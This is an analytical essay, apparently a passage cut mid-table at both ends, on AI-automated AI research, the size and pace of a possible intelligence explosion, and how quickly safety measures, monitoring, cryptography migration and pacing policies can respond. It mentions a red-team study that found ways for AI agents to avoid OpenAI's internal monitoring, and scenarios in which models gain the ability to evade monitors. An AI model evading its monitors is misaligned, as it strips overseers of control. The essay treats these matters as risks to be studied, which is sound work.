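|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 3 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 months | 12 years |
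| 0.5 | 2 times | 8 years | More than 500 years |

The gaps shrink if r is above 1 and grow if it is below 1, the same threshold as for the branching number. The model can't hold forever, because at r = 2 it implies infinitely many doublings in less than two years. Software must eventually approach some limit, so Forethought's model also includes the distance to that limit.

It also includes the initial speed-up from automation, which can matter as much as r. Suppose automation makes research eight times as fast on the first day. All the times in the table are then divided by eight, and even at r = 0.8 the first doubling takes about three weeks and the fifth about six. The gaps would be growing but still too short for most safety measures.

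### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the history of a field. If the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled six times while cumulative research doubled four times, r was 1.5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Across that range, each doubling of software efficiency could take from 0.6 to 2.8 times as long as the one before. The later paper acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

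*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates also fall on both sides of 1, with a lot of the probability above it. But the article describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

Better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, or about 1.6 doublings a year. If cumulative research doubled once a year over the same period, r (the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research) was about 1.6. If it doubled twice a year, r was about 0.8, and the gaps would grow. Companies don't publish enough about their research to show which estimate is closer.

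There is also reason to think r was lower than the history suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past efficiency gain came from innovations whose benefit grows with computing power. A feedback loop running on a fixed set of computers would miss much of that benefit. The estimates show that shrinking gaps are possible, but not that they are likely.

### How much of the research AI already does

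Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, and a model may overstate what another version of itself contributed. But a constant bias could hardly explain such a large rise, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact share.

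Research also does not speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times. Most of the possible speedup therefore comes near the end of automation, when the few tasks that still need people determine the pace.

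The amount of code written is easier to measure but a worse guide to productivity. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the second quarter, code per engineer was 8 times its 2024 level, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, it was more than 45 times that level.

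METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how the eightfold rise could affect research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, their output then grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the model assumes.

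Kwa lowered his central estimate to about 2.5 because AI may use more lines for the same job, and because people ask it for code they would never have bothered to write. One of his own examples is a web page for watching long-running agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, and gave as its reason low-value code that takes little effort to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

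Researchers' own impressions are not much more reliable. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated, at the median, that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. But in METR's controlled trial of software developers in early 2025, AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) repeated the trial with late-2025 tools and found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

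Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show people directing a growing amount of AI labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Yet people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' work.

### How much faster the models improve

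The best measure of research speed is how quickly the models improve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

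METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which means AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output implies a speedup of about 1.8 after he adjusts for the role of computing power in research. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because both numbers are so uncertain. Applying the same method to the 45-fold rise in code gives a speedup of 2.8. METR's figure covers a whole year rather than one quarter, but code has probably become an even worse guide as Claude writes more of it.

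Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's own public estimate was slightly lower. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes its August statement that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report.

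### The computing bottleneck

The main objection to rapid feedback is that AI research needs experiments, which take computing power and time. Even a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to wait for available chips, and a large training run can take months no matter how many researchers there are.

How much this objection matters depends on how well research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Better researchers may choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and make fewer mistakes. The table shows how much faster research goes when labour increases and computing power doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

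| Research labour | σ = 2 (easy to replace) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (hard to replace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times as fast | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

In the last column, research can never go more than twice as fast without more computing power. The three columns are nearly the same at today's gains in labour, so an acceleration of 1.7 or 1.8 times can't show which column will be right in the future.

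*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the best attempt to measure σ directly, shows that an explosion requires labour to replace computing power easily and AI to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Its baseline estimate is that labour and computing power replace each other easily. But when the analysis accounts for the growing size of the models companies have to experiment on, the two become strong complements, as in the last column.

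Forecasters disagree just as widely about how much researchers would have to speed up to double overall progress. Kwa estimates 3.5 times, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5 and says the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about 8. Anthropic estimated about 40, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. METR's later finding makes 40 look too high, unless AI already helps researchers far more than they think.

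Even a moderate bottleneck raises the value of r at which gaps start to shrink. In Greenblatt's formula, research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With a fixed set of computers, a doubling of software efficiency then speeds up research by only 2^0.55, or 1.46 times. The gaps shrink only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At Forethought's central value of 1.2, each doubling would take 22% longer than the one before. (An estimate of r that already allows for limited computing power doesn't need this correction.)

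In practice, companies keep buying more computers. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. By the same formula, that makes research about 1.6 times faster each year, even if AI contributes nothing more. Gaps could therefore keep shrinking for a while without much feedback, as long as companies can find the money, chips and electricity.

The evidence from 2026 is slightly against a tight bottleneck in the near term. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

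AI can also reduce the computing time that experiments need. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. If large training runs sped up by even a fraction as much, the same chips would support many more experiments.

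Another Anthropic project provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% for about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. AI can run huge numbers of cheap, small experiments, but someone still has to find out which results hold at full scale.

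OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power is already scarce. After the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, those models' use of computing power in certain training work fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

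### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought also argues that AI could speed up research in general. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does ten times as much work. AI currently adds little to the total, but once it contributes as much as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress would probably take less than a decade.

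Growth of 4% a year multiplies cumulative research about fifty times in a century. AI effort that started level with human effort and grew 25-fold a year would do the same in about two and a half years, so Forethought's estimate of a decade leaves plenty of room for delays and wasted effort. But the estimate requires AI effort to grow about 4,000-fold after it reaches the human level, and computers can replace people only where research consists mainly of thinking.

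The paper illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The first atomic bomb test would then come only about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

Work on the bomb, for example, would not have sped up so evenly, because cleverer physicists could not have made the factories produce uranium and plutonium ten times as fast. Forethought expects mathematics, computer science and simulation to speed up the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, the least. People would speed up even less, and its paper compares their position to living through a century of ordinary change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

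I find the claim plausible for fields where a computer can check the results, but much less plausible for technology as a whole. Even the narrower claim matters for safety, because finding flaws in software is one of those fields.

### The first signs of shrinking gaps

If AI doing AI research were shortening the gaps, the first signs would appear inside the companies. People would step in less often, and AI would take over choosing experiments as well as running them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds the price of computing power, which should rise if AI researchers compete for chips.

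These measures show that automation is happening, but not that it produces ever faster progress. The next sign would be unreleased models improving faster than growth in computing power can explain. Released models would show this later. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not changed. That conclusion is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

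AI could double the speed of research once and then speed it up no further, in which case the gaps would halve and stay that length. METR's single estimate of 1.9 fits this case as well as it fits the start of a feedback loop. In a loop, the speed-up would have to keep rising, perhaps to 3 and then to 5, by more than extra computing power could explain.

The early stages would be hard to see. At r = 1.2, a six-month doubling would be followed by one less than three weeks shorter, a difference well within the uncertainty of current measurements. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

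Even good access does not guarantee a timely warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

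## How much time a cluster leaves for safety work

A safety team can have plenty of time on average and still fall far behind during a cluster. Suppose each breakthrough needs six months of safety work and one team handles them one at a time. If five breakthroughs arrive a year apart, each lacks complete safety measures for six months, and the team finishes six months before the next one arrives.

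Now suppose the five arrive a month apart, and then no more arrive for over four years. The average rate is still one a year, but the team can't start on the second breakthrough until it has finished with the first.

| Breakthrough | Arrives | Team finishes | Time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | Month 1 | Month 12 | 11 months |
| 3 | Month 2 | Month 18 | 16 months |
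| 4 | Month 3 | Month 24 | 21 months |
| 5 | Month 4 | Month 30 | 26 months |

The average is now 16 months instead of 6. The team works for 30 of the 60 months in both cases, so someone looking only at its workload would think it had twice the capacity it needed.

For two months of the cluster, none of the five breakthroughs has safety measures in place, and somebody could combine them. An AI agent that has just become able to break into computers is more dangerous if another advance in the same month lets it evade its monitors.

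When the gap between breakthroughs is shorter than the response time, each breakthrough waits longer for safety measures than the one before. The difference is the response time minus the gap, or five months here. Cutting the gap from a month to two weeks would raise the average wait only from 16 months to 17. Keeping the gap at a month but cutting the safety work from six months to three would lower the average to 7 months. Once gaps are much shorter than the response time, shortening them further adds little to the wait, while a faster response still reduces it a great deal.

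Chance alone also causes delays. If breakthroughs arrive independently, averaging one a year, some will come close together, and a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average unprotected period of 9 months. At one and a half a year, the average is 15 months, nearly as long as in the cluster. At two a year, the team has no spare time, and its backlog tends to keep growing.

### Ways to shorten the queue

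The next table shows how several changes would affect the cluster of five.

| Change | Months unprotected | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 11, 16, 21, 26 | 16 |
| Two teams work in parallel | 6, 6, 10, 10, 14 | 9.2 |
| Five teams work in parallel | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| One measure covers all five but takes 12 months | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 | 10 |
| The team starts 12 months before the first breakthrough | 0, 0, 4, 9, 14 | 5.4 |
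| Each response needs the team for only the first two of its six months | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 |

Five teams would remove the queue, but each would be busy for only six months in five years. Few organisations pay specialists to be idle 90% of the time. The teams could also still have to wait if they all needed the same computers or the same manager's approval.

If a single measure covering all five breakthroughs took less than 18 months, they would be unprotected for less time on average than in the queue, although the first would be unprotected for longer. Such a measure is most likely to exist when the breakthroughs share a cause. For example, if they all come from one model, restricting access to that model limits all of them until somebody else builds a similar one. But a cascade may lead to breakthroughs that have little in common, as the cascade from farming to writing did.

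Starting early has the largest effect in the table, but the team would have to start 26 months ahead to be ready for all five breakthroughs. It would also have to guess what to work on. If half of the early work turned out to be useless, a 12-month head start would be worth only six months, and the average would be 10 months, which is still much better than 16.

The last row separates the team's own work from work that others do. If the team spends two months writing a software repair and users take four months to install it, the team can begin the next repair while users install the first. Problems queue up only where people have to handle them one at a time.

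A team that can't do any of this can still choose the order in which it handles the breakthroughs. If the fifth is the most dangerous, the team could handle it right after the first, which would cut the fifth's time without protection from 26 months to 8. The second, third and fourth would wait longer, and the average would stay at 16 months.

### Response times inside and outside companies

A company can respond fairly quickly to a problem in its own systems. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor AI agents inside the company. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all.

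OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company was by then monitoring every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This repair took at most about four months. But monitoring more runs doesn't by itself stop an agent from getting around the monitor, so a full repair may have taken longer. The four months also start with the researchers' tests, and OpenAI had presumably been running agents that needed monitoring for some time before those tests.

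Responses are fastest when they involve something nobody depends on yet. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had found weaknesses in several cryptographic algorithms. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) notes that the findings compromised no systems in use. One of the algorithms was HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that its designers had withdrawn it by 3 August. They could act within days of the disclosure because HAWK was still under evaluation.

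Laws take longer. Most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). International agreements can be slower still. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts now have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

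The gaps between advances in AI have been much shorter. Reasoning models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index every 53 days on average. At that rate, there would be about two new records during the four months of OpenAI's repair and about ten during the 18 months of the proposed law. Many of those models would need no new safety measure, but if one in five needed one, two such models would arrive before the law's measures had started.

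### Why replacing encryption takes decades

Encryption is the best-documented case of a slow response. Most secure connections on the internet have relied on RSA or elliptic curves, two kinds of *public-key cryptography*, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one large enough, but in 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it was necessary to switch to new algorithms. These algorithms, called *post-quantum cryptography*, should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

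The US standards agency, NIST, finished its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, nine years after the NSA's announcement. That November it proposed a timetable for switching to them in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). According to *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), by the security company Entrust, NIST would discourage a common version of RSA after 2030 and disallow it, along with stronger versions and elliptic-curve cryptography, after 2035.

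NIST also estimates that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the finished standard to full use. Counting from 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044, so it would have to be among the faster ones to meet the 2035 deadline. The timetable was still a draft in the summer of 2026, according to NIST's publication list, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

The Quantum Insider's *NIST Cybersecurity Center Outlines Roadmap for Secure Migration* cites SHA-1, an algorithm for checking that nobody has altered a file, as an earlier example of cryptography that took years to replace. This was partly because most systems were never designed to change cryptography quickly. Researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005 and carried out a practical one in 2017. NIST's deadline for phasing it out is the end of 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack was published.

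The White House's June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, sets a 2030 deadline for agreeing on secret keys and a 2031 deadline for signing data. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. But the order's dates cover only the most important systems, apart from a planned rule for contractors, and its text does not contain the 2035 deadline that Matishak and Martin report.

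Signatures have a later date because they are harder to replace. A browser and a website can switch to post-quantum key exchange between themselves, but changing signatures also involves the certificates that prove a website's identity and the organisations that issue them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has offered post-quantum key exchange since 2022. By April 2026, more than 65% of the traffic from human visitors to its network used post-quantum encryption, according to quantum.security. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now aims to finish replacing signatures by 2029.

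For some data, any response after the breakthrough comes too late. Somebody can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a method exists, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. Andrew Regenscheid of NIST says in *NIST's Andrew Regenscheid Explains the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) that health records and national security information may have to stay secret for decades. A record sent in 2034 that must stay private for 20 years needs encryption that will hold until 2054. Replacing the encryption in 2035 does not protect copies that an adversary already has.

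### What AI companies found in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, rumours were spreading online that AI had broken widely used encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break. The review group, called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), consists of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose and plan for such discoveries. Its listed members come from universities and companies and serve in a personal capacity.

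Anthropic had shown its results on lattices to several of these cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. The published attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which no one could come close to running. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack "falls far short" of compromising NIST's standards and recommends continuing to adopt them. Delay would leave people relying on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break.

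The NSA's warning about cryptography in use came two days later, on 2 December, and many people connected the two. The agency told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up the change at once, but did not identify the affected cryptography. The next day, UK officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and said it posed "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

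On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that settled several of these questions. While testing unreleased models in recent months, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and its warning referred to them. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, so that week's news concerned two sets of findings.

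| Claim | What was known by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic found a theoretical attack on structured lattices | Confirmed. Anthropic published it and outside cryptographers assessed it |
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed by both companies and by US and UK officials |
| NSA's warning was about the lattice attack | False, according to both companies |
| The weaknesses are in RSA or elliptic curves | Plausible but unconfirmed |
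| Someone can already use the weaknesses to read protected messages | No public evidence. Both companies deny an immediate threat to the public |

The claim about RSA and elliptic curves comes partly from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a private briefing. He told people to assume that anything using either was affected. His statement carries more weight than an outsider's guess, but he may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing what the companies found. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a sign that a common size of elliptic curve may be broken. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not say this in the guidance, and that it suggests larger versions of RSA as a temporary measure.

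The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. How much time this leaves for safety work depends on how soon someone else makes the same discoveries. Two companies succeeded separately, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, another developer with an equally strong model could probably find them too. The companies are also withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't measure the full response time.

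### An early start made for another reason

People began replacing the old cryptography because of quantum computers, long before anyone found these weaknesses. The replacement relies on different mathematics, so it happens to protect against them too. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless it undermined all the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

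Without this early start, work on new standards might have begun only in 2026. If it had again taken nine years, the standards would have been ready in 2035, and installing them would have taken another 10 to 20 years, until sometime between 2045 and 2055.

The early start helps only as long as the replacement is sound. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the lattice attack soon, though nobody knows whether they will matter in practice. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that a single discovery is less likely to defeat both. It also wants systems that let people swap algorithms quickly, which would shorten the response to a later discovery affecting any algorithm, provided that a sound alternative was available.

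### Research, deployment and politics

The longest response in the next table takes several hundred times as long as the shortest. Some of the times are plans or deadlines, which people may not meet.

| Response | Time | Main reason for the time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing HAWK | Days after disclosure | Almost none, since nobody depended on it |
| Assessing Anthropic's lattice attack | 2 weeks | Research |
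| Monitoring all of OpenAI's main training runs and evaluations | At most about 4 months | Deployment in one company |
| Moving Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems to post-quantum cryptography | About 7 months (planned) | Deployment in two companies |
| Starting most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months, once it is law | Politics and administration |
| Protecting key exchange in the most important US federal systems | 4.5 years (deadline) | Deployment across many agencies |
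| Developing the first post-quantum standards | 9 years | Research |
| Retiring the old algorithms after that | 11 years (proposed deadline) | Deployment everywhere |
| Agreeing to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons | 13 years | Politics |

Research on new encryption is slow partly because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. AI could speed this up by making many more attempts, and HAWK's withdrawal shows how this can remove a weak candidate early. CIRG asks AI companies to share their failed attacks too, including how much effort each one took. Other people can use a strong model's failed attack as evidence that a system is sound only if they know about it.

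How quickly organisations deploy a safety measure depends heavily on the priority they give it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems off the old algorithms several years from now, but after the discoveries they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that both companies recommend that others move faster too. Most organisations will find this harder. They may not know where they use the old algorithms, and the NSA's advisory has a separate step for equipment that can't be updated, which must be physically replaced however urgent the move is.

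Political decisions can take years even when no scientific problem stands in the way. Diplomats could have started drafting rules for autonomous weapons without a new discovery, but governments disagreed. The delay is much shorter when a rule already exists. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, a date officials set before the warning of 2 December. The rule therefore takes effect 30 days after the warning, although agencies will still have to replace the equipment they already own.

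Faster research would therefore shorten some responses far more than others. The standards for post-quantum cryptography took nine years, and NIST's timetable allows another eleven to retire the old algorithms. If AI had made the research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen from 20 years to about 12.

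## Which safety measures can be ready in time

Some safety measures begin only after a breakthrough. Others are decided in advance and take effect when a test shows that AI has crossed a fixed threshold. Another option is to slow AI development so that breakthroughs arrive further apart.

A reactive measure works only if it is ready before the next breakthrough. A threshold can save time because people have already designed the response and agreed to it, so only testing and deployment remain. Slowing development gives every other measure more time, but only as much as developers will accept.

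### Learning from each generation of models

Gradual progress would favour fixing safety problems as they appear. If a weaker version of every dangerous system comes first, developers can see what goes wrong, repair it and carry the repair over to the next model, without having to predict problems years ahead. DeepMind's plan relies on progress being continuous partly for this reason.

The approach is already under strain, because record-setting models have arrived every 53 days on average and a repair such as OpenAI's can take months. The repair may still work on newer models, but the company is learning from a model that is no longer the strongest.

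Companies also need a reason to act on what they learn. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers, liability law and regulation give companies incentives to make products safe. They argue that all three may be too weak for AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. A sudden advance also increases the advantage of being first, so a company gives up more by being cautious.

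Sudden progress weakens market pressure and liability in another way, because both depend on experience. Customers often learn that a product is unsafe only after it has harmed someone, and courts award damages even later. At the recent pace, about fourteen record-setting models would come out during a two-year lawsuit. The verdict would still be a useful warning if each model behaved much like the one before, but after a large jump it might concern a danger that no longer matters much.

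This argument is strongest when being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better. Liability can also influence a company before any harm occurs, if its managers expect to be sued. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't think liability is enough and calls for regulation as well, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

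### Thresholds fixed in advance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies have published one. A typical policy names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to somebody who wants to build a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for it. It also specifies the security and safeguards that a model with that ability requires.

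Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023 and since rewritten, was unusually exact about testing. It required tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability.

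How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. If each year computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a sixfold increase takes 8.7 months. But a model could reach the warning level just after a test, and nobody would know until the next one, so the table subtracts that wait.

| Pace of progress | Length of the safety margin | Longest wait for the next test | Shortest possible notice |
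|---|---|---|---|
| Twelvefold a year | 8.7 months | 3 months | 5.7 months |
| Twice as fast | 4.3 months | 3 months | 1.3 months |
| Four times as fast | 2.2 months | 1.7 months | 2 weeks |

Doubling the pace cuts the shortest notice by more than three quarters. The margin is measured in computing power, but people need a certain number of months to get safeguards working. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing them. With six months between tests and the same margin, the shortest notice in the first row would fall to 2.7 months.

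More frequent tests would give more notice, but even continuous testing can't give more than the margin allows. The calculation also assumes ability rises smoothly with effective compute. A new method equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute could use up the whole margin before the next test.

A separate problem arises when a model crosses two thresholds between tests. Suppose a company tests a model on 1 January and 1 April. The model becomes able to break into computers on 15 January, and further training makes it able to evade monitoring on 15 February. The company discovers both abilities in April, after using the model for six weeks with both abilities and neither response in place. It had planned to respond to the first ability by monitoring the model more closely, but that may no longer work.

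If thresholds are crossed independently, once a year on average, the chance of a second crossing before the next quarterly test is about 12%. If each crossing also triggers an average of 0.8 others, with an average delay of a month, the chance is about 47%. Monthly tests would reduce these figures to 4% and 27%. A policy that considers each dangerous ability separately therefore needs a plan for two appearing before the same test.

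Thresholds also depend on trustworthy tests and on a company's willingness to stop. For example, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the abilities to develop AI safely, judge its risks and hold back its development as separate requirements. A threshold can fail if any of them is missing.

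In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a stricter version, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under pressure to approve.

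His argument about braking supports the cascade view's recommendation to finish the safeguards before the first breakthrough. A threshold meets that standard only if the safeguards already work when AI crosses it. A promise to start building them at that point saves the time needed to decide, but the research and deployment still have to be done.

Some responses require little new development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes shifting computing power and staff to safety research or new applications of existing models once automated AI research exceeds set thresholds. A company can reassign computers much faster than it can invent a safeguard, and the shift would also slow the next breakthrough.

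### Attempts to slow AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They warned that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools to slow them all together do not exist. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up.

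Two months later he said that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

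Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could increase. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and companies can build it safely.

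The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. Most of the figures in the next table come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a limit on computing power.

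| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
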